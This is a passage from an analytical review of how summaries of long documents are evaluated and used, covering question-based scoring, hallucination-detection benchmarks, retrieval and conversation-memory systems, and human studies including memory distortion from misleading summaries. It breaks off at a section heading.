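*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to longer documents by using a language model for every step that involves questions. The model writes 6 to 12 questions from the source, ranked by importance, and 4 to 10 from the summary. These questions can cover how and why something happened, whereas earlier tests concentrated on names and other noun phrases. Coverage is again k / n and counts any answer, right or wrong. For faithfulness, any similarity of 0.6 or less counts as 0. Three answers with similarities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 would therefore score (1.0 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 = 0.6.

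The researchers compared the scores with human ratings from seven collections using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table gives results for the larger of the two models they used, with exact or partial matching of answers.

| Collection | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news) | 0.68 | 0.50 |
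| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| GovReport (government reports) | 0.03 | 0.52 |

The results for scientific papers and government reports come from an audit of 12 summarisers by Koh and colleagues. The values in the table seem to be based on a ranking of systems rather than of individual summaries. If so, the faithfulness score ordered 49 of the 66 possible pairs of systems as human judges did for scientific papers, but only 34 for government reports, about as many as expected by chance. Other ways of comparing answers raised the correlation for government reports to at most 0.27, which was not statistically significant.

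With so few systems, the results are also unstable. For scientific papers, agreement on coverage was 0.67 with 3 to 6 questions, 0.39 with 9 to 15 and 0.58 with 12 to 18. Nguyen and colleagues report that documents in both collections average about 27,000 words, but they probably counted characters, since the same table gives 105 words for one-sentence news summaries. The documents would then average about 4,500 words.

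Three reviewers found that 92% of the questions were about key information and 98% could be answered from the source. But they judged that only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should contain. A summary can therefore get a perfect score for coverage and still omit something important that wasn't in the questions.

The system's most practical feature is that it uses failed questions to revise the summary. If coverage is too low, the software gives the model the source, the current summary and the list of unanswered questions, and tells it to revise the summary to answer them. If coverage is acceptable but faithfulness is too low, the software gives the model the questions whose answers differed between the source and the summary, along with the answers from the source. The software then tests the revised summary and repeats the process if necessary.

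Among patent summaries with coverage below 0.60, average coverage rose from 0.43 to 0.79 after revision. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used the same test to guide the revisions and to grade them. They also set the model to give nearly identical output each time, so it probably wrote the same questions about a source in each round. The revised summary would then have been graded on questions that the model had been told to answer. Human ratings of the revised summaries, or new questions written by someone else, would be a better test.

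By the system's own measure, revising all the summaries of scientific papers raised coverage from 0.53 to 0.59 but lowered faithfulness from 0.78 to 0.73. Inherited errors could also misdirect the repair. If a faulty detail in the question makes a true statement look unsupported, the software will list that statement for correction.

### Detecting hallucinations in novels

A simpler alternative to writing questions is to give a model the source and the summary and ask it to judge the summary. *LongNovel* tests this on its sound and flawed summaries. The next table shows balanced accuracy.

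| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79% | 77% | 81% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 67% | 68% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 74% | 68% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 59% | 60% | 55% | 52% |

The researchers say that performance generally declined with length, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's did not. The benchmark has only 100 summaries at each of the two longest lengths, so small differences may be due to chance. At 100,000 tokens, the 95% confidence interval is 65% to 82% for GPT-5.2 and 75% to 90% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

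The models failed in different ways that the averages don't show. At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 accepted 98% of the sound summaries but caught only 36% of the flawed ones. A small Llama model got every case wrong at the two longest lengths because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of giving a valid verdict. A version of MiniCheck, the checker that Wan and colleagues used, caught 2% of the flawed summaries at 16,000 tokens and none at 100,000, although its developers designed it to check single sentences against shorter texts.

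GPT-5.2 identified 83% of wrong numbers but only 36% of errors in the timing or order of events. A wrong number often conflicts with a single line of the source, while checking the order of events may require passages from several chapters. Models also rejected sound summaries because of harmless rewording or missing minor details. Some models "corrected" a sentence by repeating it unchanged, and others described an error and then concluded that there was none.

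The order of the input mattered here, as it did for GPT-4o in the experiments by Wan and colleagues. With 64,000-token sources, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% when the summary came after the novel and 40% when it came before.

Checking the summary in pieces, each against the most relevant part of the novel, did not reliably help. It made little difference to GPT-5.2's results at 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 caught 92% of the flawed summaries this way but accepted only 8% of the sound ones. The procedure rejects a summary if any piece fails, so a sound summary is more likely to be rejected the more pieces it has. If a checker wrongly rejected 5% of sound pieces, a sound summary of 20 pieces would pass only 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20).

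Extra training on the benchmark's shorter examples was more effective, improving Qwen3-8B from 48% to 76% at 100,000 tokens. However, the researchers produced the training and test errors in the same ways, so the gain may be smaller on errors from other summarisers.

### What a score can establish about a long source

A faithfulness score should stay the same if a summary's wording changes but its meaning does not. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six automatic scores on science fiction stories, court judgments and groups of scientific papers. GPT-4o edited the summaries in seven ways that were meant to preserve their accuracy, such as paraphrasing them or replacing a statement with an equivalent negative one. All six scores changed to some degree. MiniCheck was among the steadiest, while AlignScore,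 which Ou and Lapata used in their tests of merging, often fell sharply on the legal summaries. No person confirmed that every edit kept the meaning, so some of the score changes may have been justified.

Scores depended heavily on how much of the source the software consulted. For each summary sentence, it found the most similar source sentences and could add neighbouring sentences on each side. On the same unedited legal summaries, AlignScore averaged 0.36 with no neighbouring sentences, 0.52 with one on each side and 0.64 with two. A score of 0.64 therefore doesn't mean that 64% of a summary is accurate, and two scores are comparable only if they come from the same procedure.

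Four of the scores also tended to be lower for broad statements that resembled many parts of a story or judgment. Mujahid and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores are less reliable when the evidence is scattered. They had no human judgements to compare the scores with, so they cannot rule out that the broad statements really were less accurate. Their explanation is plausible, given that automatic checkers did poorly in *FABLES*, where some claims depended on the whole book.

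The number of questions limits how much of the source a test can cover. If a source contains 200 facts and a model writes 12 questions about different ones at random, there is a 6% chance that a particular fact will be tested. Ranking questions by importance makes the test more likely to cover central facts, but less likely to cover minor ones. A dozen questions can show that a summary has missed several main points, but they can't show that it includes a specific exception a lawyer needs.

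The reliability of a verdict on a whole summary depends on how common errors are. At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 82% of the flawed summaries in *LongNovel* and accepted 84% of the sound ones. If those rates held elsewhere, the results would be as follows.

| Share of summaries that are flawed | Rejected summaries that are flawed | Accepted summaries that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 2% |
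| 50% | 84% | 18% |
| 90% | 98% | 66% |

Book summaries may be closest to the last row, since only four of the 130 in *FABLES* were entirely faithful. (*LongNovel* accepts summaries with minor inaccuracies, so its share of flawed summaries would be lower.) When so few summaries are faithful, a user learns little from a rejection, and most of the accepted summaries still contain errors. A specific mismatch is more useful, because a person can look up the disputed answer in the source without reading all of it.

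## Machines that answer from a summary instead of the source

Question-based tests grade a summary by comparing answers based on it with answers based on the source. The same comparison can also measure how much accuracy a model loses or gains when it answers from the summary alone.

### OpenAI's test on books and film scripts

Wu and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with summaries from their hierarchical summariser. A separate model, UnifiedQA, used the summaries to answer NarrativeQA questions about whole books and film scripts. It had no access to the original text and no extra training for the task.

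The team tested the final summary of each work and a more detailed version, made by joining end to end the summaries that the model had merged to produce the final one. The table compares both versions with an earlier system by Izacard and Grave that retrieved passages from the original. ROUGE-L and METEOR both measure how closely an answer matches the wording of a correct one, but METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and other forms of the same word.

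| What the answering model received | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Final summary | 18.5 | 9.0 |
| Joined summaries from the step before | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Passages retrieved from the source | 32.0 | 11.1 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because UnifiedQA produced the answers in both. Each merge was meant to shorten the text by a factor of five to ten. The last merge lowered the ROUGE-L score by 2.6 points, or about an eighth.

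The gap between summaries and retrieved passages is harder to interpret because the answering models were different. Smaller versions of UnifiedQA did substantially worse with the same kind of summaries, and Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that the answering model was a main bottleneck. The gap is also much larger on ROUGE-L (11 points) than on METEOR (0.6), so some answers from the summaries may have been right but worded differently from the reference answers.

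The questions also favour summaries, because the question writers worked from Wikipedia summaries of the books and films. Questions drawn from the sources would probably have lowered the summaries' scores, as in the example with 200 facts.

### Generic and question-focused summaries

In *Automatic Summarization System coupled with a Question-Answering System (QAAS)*, Torres-Moreno, St-Onge and colleagues (2009) compared generic and question-focused summaries on the same 308 factual questions, such as how far the Moon is from the Earth. They used about 20,000 articles from the French newspaper *Le Monde*. For generic summaries, their extractive summariser, Cortex, ranked sentences by features such as word frequency, and for question-focused ones it favoured sentences that resembled the question. A question-answering program then searched the shortened articles.

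| Share of sentences kept | Correct answers, generic | Correct answers, question-focused |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (full text) | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 42 | 51 |
| 30% | 38 | 54 |
| 20% | 33 | 52 |
| 10% | 26 | 52 |

Generic summaries that kept a tenth of the sentences nearly halved the number of correct answers. The summarizer, Cortex, copied sentences unchanged, so omissions probably caused most of this loss. The question-answering program still gave 179 responses from the summaries, compared with 187 from the full text. When the right sentence was missing, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of none.

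Torres-Moreno and colleagues report a loss of 1% to 3% from question-focused summaries. That figure presumably refers to a score that gives more weight to the answers the program ranked as most certain. The score fell from 30.9 to 29.7 at the shortest summary length, but the number of correct answers rose slightly.

These results come from a weak system, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly even from the full text. The percentages also understate the length of the summaries, since those with a fifth of the sentences contained almost a third of the words.

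Models from 2026 benefit much more from question-focused summaries. Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Highlight-Then-Summarize*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read documents averaging about 15,000 tokens and write summaries of about 460 tokens, or 3% of the length. Sonnet had the question but not the correct answer. Two other models then answered the question from either the document or the summary.

| Answering model and input | Documents up to 20,000 tokens | 20,000 to 40,000 | Over 40,000 | Average |
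|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Flash, document | 77.3% | 75.3% | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, summary | 97.7% | 94.4% | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, document | 98.9% | 89.9% | 78.3% | 89.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, summary | 100% | 96.6% | 95.7% | 97.4% |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the gain grew from about 1 point on the shortest documents to 17 on the longest. The percentages for the longest documents are consistent with a group of only 23 questions, in which case the 17-point gain amounts to four questions. Qwen gained about 20 points at every length and scored higher still, 96.7%, with both the document and the summary. Opus did slightly better with the summary alone than with both.

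Summarising a document for a particular question involves much of the work of answering it, so Sonnet may have written the answer into many of the summaries. Without knowing Sonnet's own accuracy on the full documents, we can't separate the benefit of a shorter text from the benefit of Sonnet's work. The summaries also had to be good enough to help. When Qwen wrote its own summaries and read them alongside the document, average accuracy fell to 69.3% with 140-token summaries but rose to 85.9% with summaries of about 1,040 tokens.

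Question-focused summaries can also contain hallucinations. Xia and colleagues trained small models to quote evidence, summarise it and then answer. In one example, a trained model had to choose which statement about Han Kang's novel *The Vegetarian* a document supported. It found a relevant passage but added a claim, absent from the document, that the judges of the International Booker Prize had called the novel unsettling, subtle and beautiful. The model repeated this claim in its summary and chose the wrong option. A related model without this training answered correctly.

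One way to catch a bad summary is to check whether a model can get the answer from it. Spinoso-Di Piano and Cheung (2024), in *Does This Summary Answer My Question?*, had a summariser write ten candidates for each question. Llama 3 answered the question from the source, and the software then calculated how likely Llama 3 was to give the same answer from each candidate. The score for a candidate was:

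P(summary | source, question)^(1 − λ) × P(answer | summary, question)^λ

The first factor is the probability that the summariser gave to the candidate summary, and the second is the probability of the answer given that summary. The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. Suppose one summary has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and another has 0.2 and 0.6. With λ at 0, the software picks the first summary. With λ at 0.5, the scores are 0.20 and 0.35, so it picks the second.

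With the best values of λ, this method chose better summaries than random selection in 80% of comparisons, where "better" means closer to a human-written summary. Choosing by the summariser's own probabilities beat random selection in only 40%, and using the answer alone (λ = 1) was usually worse than choosing at random. The experiment did not test whether readers or models answered more questions correctly. If Llama 3's first answer was wrong, summaries that led to the same mistake scored higher.

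### Summaries as a search index

Many question-answering systems search for relevant passages and give the model only those. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, works best when one passage contains the whole answer. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) measures how much harder the search becomes when the answer depends on two facts in different places. In a million-token text divided into 5,730 passages, the software had to return the top 890 to cover all the evidence for such questions, while typical systems return five or ten.

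A summary can bring together facts from different passages before anyone searches. RAPTOR, a system from 2024, groups similar passages and summarises each group, then repeats the process on the summaries to build a tree. A search can return an original passage for a question about a detail, or a higher-level summary for a broader question.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, compared retrieval methods, including retrieval from summaries, with giving the model the full text. They took questions from 12 collections, including NarrativeQA, and removed those that GPT-4o could answer without any text. Retrieval from summaries performed about as well as the full text, while ordinary passage retrieval did worse. The full text was generally better for stories and Wikipedia articles, and retrieval was better for dialogues.

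RAPTOR keeps the original passages at the bottom of its tree and adds summaries that help the software search them, so its result doesn't show that summaries can replace a source.

Microsoft's GraphRAG also uses summaries, but it extracts people, places and other entities from the text, links them in a network and summarises each cluster. In a comparison cited in *MacRAG* (2025), GraphRAG did worse than RAPTOR on questions that combine several passages, while RAPTOR did about as well as two other kinds of index. The structure of the index therefore matters, as well as whether it contains summaries.

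An index can also miss a relevant document if the document's summary leaves out the detail that makes it relevant. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of scientific paper search, notes that abstracts give the main result but often omit other critical details. A paper whose methods section answers the question can therefore look unrelated. Liu and colleagues make the same point about AI summaries in search systems, where an omission or error can pass unnoticed into the answer.

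### Facts scattered over many documents

Some questions depend on facts whose importance becomes clear only when a reader puts several documents together. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Bram Stoker's *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper reports. To count Dracula's victims, a reader has to connect a ship's log that records the crew disappearing, a newspaper report of an unnamed corpse tied to the helm, and a description of the vampire in a diary.

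MemAgent, a system that keeps running notes as it reads, dropped the crew's deaths from its notes before it reached the passages that would have linked them to Dracula. Wu and colleagues described this weakness with their mystery novel example. MemAgent had the question while it was reading, but it still dropped the deaths because they did not yet look relevant.

The team's system, R3Con, first has a model summarise what each document contributes to the question. The model then summarises each document again with access to the first summaries of all the others. In this second round, it identified the corpse in the newspaper as the captain, because the log's last entry mentions his plan to tie himself to the wheel. R3Con then returns to the original documents, organises the relevant facts in a table or other structure, and answers from that structure and the summaries.

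R3Con found all 13 victims, while none of nine other systems, including RAPTOR and MemAgent, worked out the deaths on the ship. On two collections of questions about large sets of documents, R3Con was 19.9 and 8.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of the nine. These results can't be credited to the summaries alone, because R3Con also went back to the source and used software to analyse the facts.

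### Long conversations replaced by a summary

Chatbots and AI agents also need to answer questions about conversations that are too long or too expensive to reread. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) compared ways of storing such conversations, using 699 questions from the LoCoMo test. GPT-4o answered from the full conversation, retrieved passages, a list of extracted facts or a rolling summary. To produce the rolling summary, a form of incremental updating, a model compressed the history every 40 messages and kept the last five in full.

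| What the model could consult | Several passages combined | Dates and times | Open-domain | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 57.4% | 62.3% | 59.4% | 59.9% |
| Retrieved passages | 35.5% | 50.2% | 47.9% | 43.9% |
| Extracted facts | 22.3% | 31.2% | 34.4% | 28.0% |
| Rolling summary and last five messages | 5.3% | 0.9% | 22.9% | 5.7% |
| Last five messages only | 3.9% | 0.3% | 24.0% | 5.0% |

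Adding the rolling summary to the last five messages barely improved the answers. On open-domain questions, which also draw on general knowledge, the five messages alone did slightly better. In An's separate test with planted facts, a user's instruction to use type hints (a kind of label in program code) "everywhere" became a preference for type hints in the summary, which dropped the word that made it a strict rule. The model reproduced such facts exactly 14% of the time from summaries and 91% of the time from retrieved passages.

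Extracted facts did better than the rolling summary but worse than passages in the original wording. On another 841 questions that each needed only one fact, accuracy was 82.6% with passages and 49.3% with extracted facts. But on 446 questions that could not be answered from the conversation, the model correctly declined to answer more often with extracted facts (15.0%) than with passages (6.5%), perhaps because the extracted facts included less related material that it could mistake for an answer.

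An also deleted random tokens (words and word parts) from the stored passages. Accuracy was 43.9% with the complete passages, 35.5% with 80% of the tokens, 23.9% with 60%, 14.6% with 40% and 9.0% with 20%. A summariser selects what to keep, so its summaries should give higher accuracy than random deletion at the same length.

In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, Hayashi and Shin (2026) found much smaller losses with newer models. Each of their 180 questions gave a user's request and four possible replies, and the model had to choose the one that best suited the user. The correct choice depended on something in an earlier conversation of about 157,000 characters. The summaries and the retrieved sentences were each about 5% as long as the conversation. GPT-5.6-terra wrote the summaries without access to the request. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of GPT-5.6-terra,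 then that of Claude Opus 5.5.

| What the correct reply depended on | Full conversation | Retrieved sentences | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stereotypical preference | 46.7 / 53.3 | 53.3 / 56.7 | 66.7 / 66.7 |
| A preference that goes against stereotype | 46.7 / 56.7 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 36.7 / 33.3 |
| A neutral preference | 26.7 / 40.0 | 33.3 / 46.7 | 40.0 / 60.0 |
| Background from therapy | 46.7 / 50.0 | 30.0 / 56.7 | 56.7 / 56.7 |
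| Health and medical conditions | 20.0 / 36.7 | 20.0 / 43.3 | 20.0 / 26.7 |
| A request to forget a preference | 73.3 / 90.0 | 56.7 / 73.3 | 40.0 / 56.7 |
| All questions | 43.3 / 54.4 | 40.6 / 54.4 | 43.3 / 50.0 |

Overall, accuracy with summaries or retrieved sentences did not differ significantly from accuracy with the full conversation. When summaries were only 1% of the conversation's length, accuracy fell to 36.7% for GPT-5.6-terra and 41.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Without any conversation, the models scored 20.0% and 21.7%, about the same as guessing.

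The averages combine question types with very different results, although each type has only 30 questions. Summaries led to better answers than the full conversation when the user's preference was stereotypical or neutral, but worse answers when it went against stereotype. For example, one user went against stereotype by preferring modern skincare products to traditional remedies. The summary focused on the user's interest in art and left out this preference, while the retrieved sentences included it. Both models chose the right reply when given the retrieved sentences and the wrong one when given the summary.

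The largest loss, 33.3 points for both models, came when users had asked the assistant to forget a preference. Hayashi and Shin suggest that a summary can keep the preference but omit the later request to forget it, though they did not test this. A summary can therefore describe one part of a conversation accurately and still lead to a wrong answer if it omits a later part that cancels the first.

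Several differences may explain why summaries nearly matched the full conversation in Hayashi and Shin's experiment but almost completely failed in An's. Hayashi and Shin's summariser processed the whole conversation at once, while An's rolling summary went through about seven rounds of compression because the LoCoMo conversations average 294 messages. Hayashi and Shin also asked for summaries under the headings of preferences, background and concerns, which suited their questions. Their models were newer than An's and chose between four replies, while An's had to produce a date or a name.

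Other results fall between these two. *Memori* (2026), a paper by the developers of the product it tests, reports 81.95% accuracy on LoCoMo from stored facts and summaries, compared with 87.52% from the full conversation. *AgentMemBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which summaries of summaries kept surprisingly high recall after more than 96% of the text had been removed. An's results with a rolling summary are therefore a poor guide to how conversation summaries perform in general.

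### When a summary is the better input

A generic summary can save a lot of money when people ask many questions about one source. Suppose 50 people each ask a question about a 100,000-token report. If the model reads the whole report every time, it processes five million tokens. If it reads the report once, writes a 2,000-token summary, and answers every question from that, it processes 200,000. But if it writes a separate question-focused summary for each person, it processes 5.1 million. Question-focused summaries are therefore worth using only if they improve accuracy or a cheaper model writes them.

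A low price per question can also be misleading if many of the answers are wrong. Answering An's 699 questions cost $2.41 in total with the rolling summary and $3.84 with retrieved passages. But the passages produced many more correct answers, so a thousand correct answers cost $12.50 with passages and about $60 with the summary. A conversation summary also has to be updated as the conversation grows, while a retrieval system only has to index the new messages.

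The second argument for summaries is that they remove distracting material. When Hayashi and Shin gave the models only the passage that revealed the relevant preference, about 1% of the conversation, accuracy was 15.6 points higher than with the full conversation for both models. Real systems can't select passages this perfectly, but the result shows how much a model can gain from a shorter text that contains the right facts. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026) reports a similar benefit in summarizing medical papers for the general public. Models working from abstracts were about five times as fast as those working from full papers, and their summaries scored higher overall.

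A generic summary should also work well for overview questions, because it has already collected information that is spread over the whole source. There is little direct evidence for this, because neither conversation test has a separate category for such questions. The closest result is the advantage on stereotypical preferences, where a general picture of the user was often enough.

On this evidence, a question-focused summary is most likely to beat the full text when the source is long and a capable model writes the summary. A generic summary is reasonable for answering many questions about a source's main points at low cost. The original text is safer for dates, exact wording, exceptions and later corrections. A system can also keep both the summary and the original. When An stored extracted facts alongside the original passages, accuracy was 42.5%, compared with 43.9% for passages alone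 (not a significant difference) and 28.0% for facts alone.

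## People who answer from a summary

The question-answering program in the *Le Monde* experiment usually gave a wrong answer when the summary left out the sentence it needed. A person can instead leave the question blank, answer from memory or open the source. Experiments with human readers therefore measure how people handle a flawed summary as well as what the summary contains.

### Time saved and answers lost

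Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, gave 20 graduate students either short news articles or summaries of them, and timed the students on three tasks. The students answered four questions about a text, chose which of 11 topic tags applied to a text, and rated the similarity of two articles from 1 to 4 after reading either both articles or both summaries. Each article had one human-written summary and eight machine summaries of similar length. Nobody saw two versions of the same article, and the website blocked copying and searching. All the students spoke English as a second language but had excellent scores on English exams.

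The table shows the results, with the eight machine summarisers averaged. The questions in the first three rows came from the full articles.

| Measure | Full article | Human summary | Machine summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: share attempted | 89% | 54% | 47% |
| Questions: share exactly right | 51% | 27% | 24% |
| Questions: time per text | 212 s | 83 s | 89 s |
| Topic tags: share correct | 88% | 91% | 89% |
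| Topic tags: time per text | 73 s | 34 s | 29 s |
| Similarity: correlation with reference ratings | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Similarity: time per pair | 38 s | 20 s | 22 s |

Summaries more than halved the time students needed to tag an article and did not lower their accuracy. Pu and colleagues suggest that an overall judgement requires less information than a specific question does, and that the extra detail in a full article can make that judgement harder. The students did tend to choose too many tags when they had the whole article. However, the accuracy scores are less impressive than they look, because they seem to count 1,100 yes-or-no decisions (11 tags for each of 100 articles). Most tags don't apply to a given article, so someone who chose none would probably get most of those decisions right.

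The quality of the summary mattered more when people rated similarity. Summaries by humans and by three models, including GPT-3, led to better ratings than the full articles did. Summaries by the other five summarisers led to worse ratings.

On specific questions, the share of exactly right answers fell by about half when students had a summary instead of the article, mostly because they attempted fewer questions. When they attempted one, they were exactly right 57% of the time with the article, 51% with the human summary and 50% with a machine summary. The students seem to have recognised most of the gaps in the summaries once they were asked about the missing information.

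Pu and colleagues conclude that the time saved outweighs the loss of accuracy. Readers gave about 34 correct answers per hour of work from the articles, 47 from the human summaries and 38 from the machine summaries, which supports this conclusion. Correct answers per hour is a sensible measure for someone with many articles to get through, but the wrong one for someone who needs the answer to a particular question, because summaries of other articles will not supply it.

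A summary may be good for one task and poor for another. GPT-3's summaries ranked second for tagging but second to last for answering questions, because they described events in general terms. GPT-3's summary of a report about an elderly couple left out their names, their ages and the dates. The summary by BRIO, a model trained on news summaries, included all of these. The students answered 31% of the article-based questions exactly right using BRIO's summaries and 20% using GPT-3's.

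### Correct answers marked as wrong

Pu and colleagues also wrote four questions from each human summary, and these reversed the result. Readers of the human summary answered 54% of them exactly right, compared with 32% for readers of the full article, who also took three times as long (280 seconds against 94). Yet the article readers attempted 86% of these questions, almost as many as the summary readers.

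Much of the difference comes from how the answers are marked. A question may have several correct answers in the article but only one in the summary, as with the question about rain in Cambridgeshire. Someone who has read the whole article can therefore give a correct answer that is marked wrong because it isn't in the summary.

Longer sources should make this problem worse because they contain more acceptable answers. An examiner can reduce it by searching the source for every acceptable answer, as Pu and colleagues did for the questions they wrote from the articles.

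Readers of the machine summaries got 18% of the summary-based questions exactly right, compared with 24% of the article-based ones. Questions drawn from one summary favour that summary, and another summary of the same article may contain different facts. Ten students answered one set of questions and ten others answered the second, so individual ability may explain some of the difference between the two sets, but probably not the reversal.

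### Links between a summary and its source

Pu's students had either the article or a summary, whereas Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, gave people both texts side by side and tested whether links between them helped. When a reader pointed at a phrase in the summary, the software highlighted the matching passage in the source. A phrase without a link might have no basis in the source, and a phrase that contradicted the source could link to the passage that refuted it. According to one summary written for a patient, her doctor had requested tests to monitor her blood pressure, but in the linked passage the doctor had recorded it as stable.

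GPT-4 summarized doctors' notes of about 300 words in about 150 words. The analysis covered 20 people, most of them from a patient and family advisory council, with a median age of 60 among those who gave it. Each person answered four questions about summaries that contained real GPT-4 hallucinations, then four about summaries that doctors had checked. They had links for half of the questions in each group. Every question had five options, any number of which could be right, so a random guess had about a 3% chance of being correct.

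When the summary contained hallucinations, people answered 70% of the questions correctly with links and 12.5% without them. They were also faster with links, taking 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. When the summary had been checked, they answered 90% correctly with links and 75% without, but this difference was not statistically significant. Across both kinds of summary, links cut the average time per question from 2.5 minutes to 1.4.

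The figure of 12.5% is low for people who had a 300-word source on the screen. But it doesn't show how often readers miss errors in ordinary use, because Kambhamettu and colleagues wrote the questions so that readers had to notice and resolve a disagreement between the two texts. The sample was also small (the percentages correspond to 28 and 5 correct answers out of 40), though the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

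People were no less confident in their answers without the links, although far more of those answers were wrong. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is right, since someone who takes a wrong statement from a clear summary may feel as sure as someone who has found the right passage in the source.

Links can also mislead. Medical experts reviewed 159 links and found 129 completely correct, 12 incorrect, and 18 that matched passages with a slightly different meaning. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link can make a false claim look well supported. An expert took 10 to 25 minutes per note to check a summary and its links. If checking time grew in proportion to the source's length, a 30,000-word record would take 17 to 42 hours.

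### Memory after a misleading summary

People also read summaries of things they have already seen or heard, such as a meeting they attended. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested whether a wrong summary can distort what people remember. The source was a 25-second video, so the experiment doesn't show how well summarisers handle long inputs.

The blog article *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants watched an animated clip of a red car hitting a pedestrian at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary and took a test of 12 questions with two options each. The researchers had edited AI-written summaries so that some participants read about the wrong sign. Among the 328 people in the analysis, 83.6% of those with an accurate summary chose the right sign,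 compared with 44.8% of those with a misleading one. On a question about whether it was day or night, 96.6% were right, so most people had not forgotten the clip as a whole.

The gap of 38.8 points is not purely the harm done by the wrong summary, because an accurate summary can also remind people of the sign. Sim and colleagues describe only these two groups, with no group that read nothing. A simple model can separate the two effects. Suppose a share t of readers take their answer from the summary, and the rest answer from memory with accuracy a. Then:

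- with an accurate summary, t + (1 − t) × a = 0.836
- with a misleading summary, (1 − t) × a = 0.448

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives t = 0.39, which makes a about 0.73. On these assumptions, people without a summary would have been right about 73% of the time. The accurate summary raised that by about 10 points, and the misleading one lowered it by about 28.

The sign question also can't show why people followed the summary. Some may have come to remember the wrong sign, while others may never have noticed the sign and reasonably relied on the text. With only two options and no "don't know", both groups would give the same answer.

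The timing may have strengthened the effect. Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns ran the original stop-sign experiments in 1978, using slides of an accident and 1,242 participants. They found that misleading information had a larger effect when people received it just before the test than immediately after the event. Sim's participants read the summary and took the test in the same session, so they were more like a witness who reads a report before giving evidence than an employee who skims meeting minutes and needs a detail a month later.

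### When the source is a text

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a written source in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. Their 432 participants read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), states that errors in such a report can distort people's memory and perceptions of the incident. Two safeguards, including having readers actively review the report, gave partial protection.

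Another experiment with a written source found a much weaker effect. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) showed 180 people an article. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, readers of the misleading summary had slightly more false memories than the honest and no-intervention groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories.

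The two results are compatible. If the 180 people were divided evenly, each group had only 36 members, too few to detect a moderate effect reliably. The 180 could also answer "unsure", an option Sim's participants lacked, so people with no clear memory did not have to choose between guessing and relying on the summary. And the sign was a single detail the researchers had picked, while false memories of an article may be spread over several statements. The harm from a wrong summary therefore probably varies a good deal with the detail and the form of the question.

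A well-written summary can also help people learn. In the first of two experiments in *Generating the Past* (2025), with 193 participants, people who read an AI-written summary of the Seattle General Strike answered more factual questions about it than people who read a human-written one. But Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun found that people who learned from AI summaries came away with shallower knowledge than people who searched the web, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. If AI summaries are easier to remember, their errors may be too, but testing that would require a summary with known errors.

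### Labels and distrust

In Sim's experiment, misleading summaries distorted participants' memory just as much when the summaries were labelled as AI-written, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026). Participants' familiarity with AI and trust in it made no difference either.

A label may fail because it applies to every sentence equally. If one of a summary's 25 statements is false, the label gives the reader no reason to doubt that statement more than the others. A reader who distrusted them all would avoid the error but lose the benefit of the summary. Links and active review are more promising because they make the reader consider particular statements.

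People may also be influenced by a text they distrust. *First Impressions* (2026) studied AI summaries that appeared alongside user reviews. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful and sided with them when the two conflicted. Yet the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. The paper argues that warnings designed to lower trust may not work on these readers, who are already sceptical but don't realise that the summary has influenced them. Someone checking a contract might read more critically than these participants, who were making everyday choices between sources of opinion.

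### Why omissions are harder to notice

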